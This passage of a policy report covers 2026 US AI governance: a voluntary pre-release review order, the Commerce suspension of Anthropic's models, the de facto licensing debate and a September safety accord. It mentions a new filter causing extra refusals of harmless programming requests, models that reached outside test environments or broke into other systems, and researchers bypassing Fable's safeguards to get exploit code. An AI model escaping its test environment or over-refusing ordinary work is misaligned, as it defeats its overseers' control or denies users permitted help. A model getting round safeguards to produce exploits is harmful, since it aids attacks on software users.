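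Both versions described government review as voluntary. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and the order Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* cites an unnamed source who said Sacks had secured the shorter period and helped push for language ruling out compulsory licences.

The signed order sets up a staged review. Agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*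 (2026), nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Biden's order had required companies to hand over information but had not asked to use their models before release. Trump's order required nothing, which made it less binding on paper, but it was more intrusive because it invited companies to hand over the models themselves.

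In Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, the legal scholar J. Benton Heath pointed out that the order's 30-day period ends with release to trusted partners. Many summaries describe the period as a review before public release, but the order doesn't say that. It sets no deadline for releasing the model to everyone else and no criteria for choosing the partners. Heath worried that the government and a few leading companies could together restrict a model to these partners indefinitely, which would suit companies that wanted protection from competitors.

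In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked what would happen if officials found a problem with a model and the developer disagreed. Because the scheme is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the model anyway. The Brennan Center also doubted that the government could do the work, because the administration had cut a third of the staff of the main civilian cybersecurity agency.

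Critics disagreed about whether the order was too weak or too strong. Senator Sanders said that it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Lennett reported that the analyst Adam Thierer called the order's voluntary character a "fiction". The administration's actions over the following month supported Thierer's view more than Sanders's.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a government letter ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts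 Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

The letter did not bar Americans from using the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government published neither the letter nor its legal basis. Just Security considered the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. The act lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters about chips bound for China, but never one this broad. It is not obvious that this power covers a model that finds flaws in software, and without the letter outsiders could not judge how officials had connected the model to weapons of mass destruction.

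The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a rival's Kimi K2.7, so others with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

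Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Some of these commitments built on nearly two years of earlier cooperation. The government had just kept Anthropic's best product off the market for more than two weeks, so it is hard to tell how freely the company made these promises.

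In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that the directive met none of those conditions.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. It had planned an open launch but, at the government's request, gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said it did not want this arrangement to become the "long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch in July.

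Adam Conner, of the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that these events created a licensing system in practice. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) stressed that the administration had still not released the framework required by the June order. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

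Conner had made the longer argument in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He conceded that no single step amounted to licensing, but argued that together the steps let the president set the standards, choose who got early access and decide when the public could have a model. OpenAI had agreed to a request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner called the result a "stark contradiction" of the June order's disclaimer.

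Others had reached the same view much earlier, including people with different politics. On the day GPT-5.6 came out, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, called the supposedly voluntary programme an involuntary licensing regime. The journalist Timothy Lee drew the same conclusion three days later in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026).

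The legal contradiction is less clear than the political one. The disclaimer covers only what that section of the order authorises. It doesn't limit powers Commerce already has under other laws, and export control law is itself a licensing system. The administration could therefore truthfully say that the June order created no licensing requirement while Commerce demanded a licence under a different statute.

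Anthropic released its models without a formal licence and the government intervened three days later, which is closer to a product recall, whereas OpenAI held back a public launch until officials approved it, which is much closer to licensing. But OpenAI didn't refuse to wait, so its case doesn't prove that approval was compulsory. Later releases would be better evidence. If developers routinely wait for approval, it matters little to them that the law doesn't require it.

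Under an ordinary licensing law, a company would at least know what standard to meet, how long a decision may take and where to appeal. The public cannot check any of this under the secret framework. Conner imagined a president giving one political party early access to a powerful model and denying it to the other. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a government able to hold up a company's revenue could demand concessions unrelated to safety, including limits on speech. Either could happen without bad intentions at the start, and both would be harder to detect while the rules are secret.

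### The September accord

Trump's next step relied on promises. On 29 September, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Several of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside test environments or broken into other systems.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

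- controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it hacks other systems;
- an internal team that verifies the controls and sees that problems are fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal requirements, although it says that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei described it as only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

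Two months later, on 3 December, Trump's AI task force and the companies agreed deadlines for four goals of what Semafor called a "nonbinding accord", in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. A company that misses the date breaks no law, though the FTC has long treated broken public promises as deception and could try to do so here. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), so the companies are due to hire auditors before settling the standards those auditors will check.
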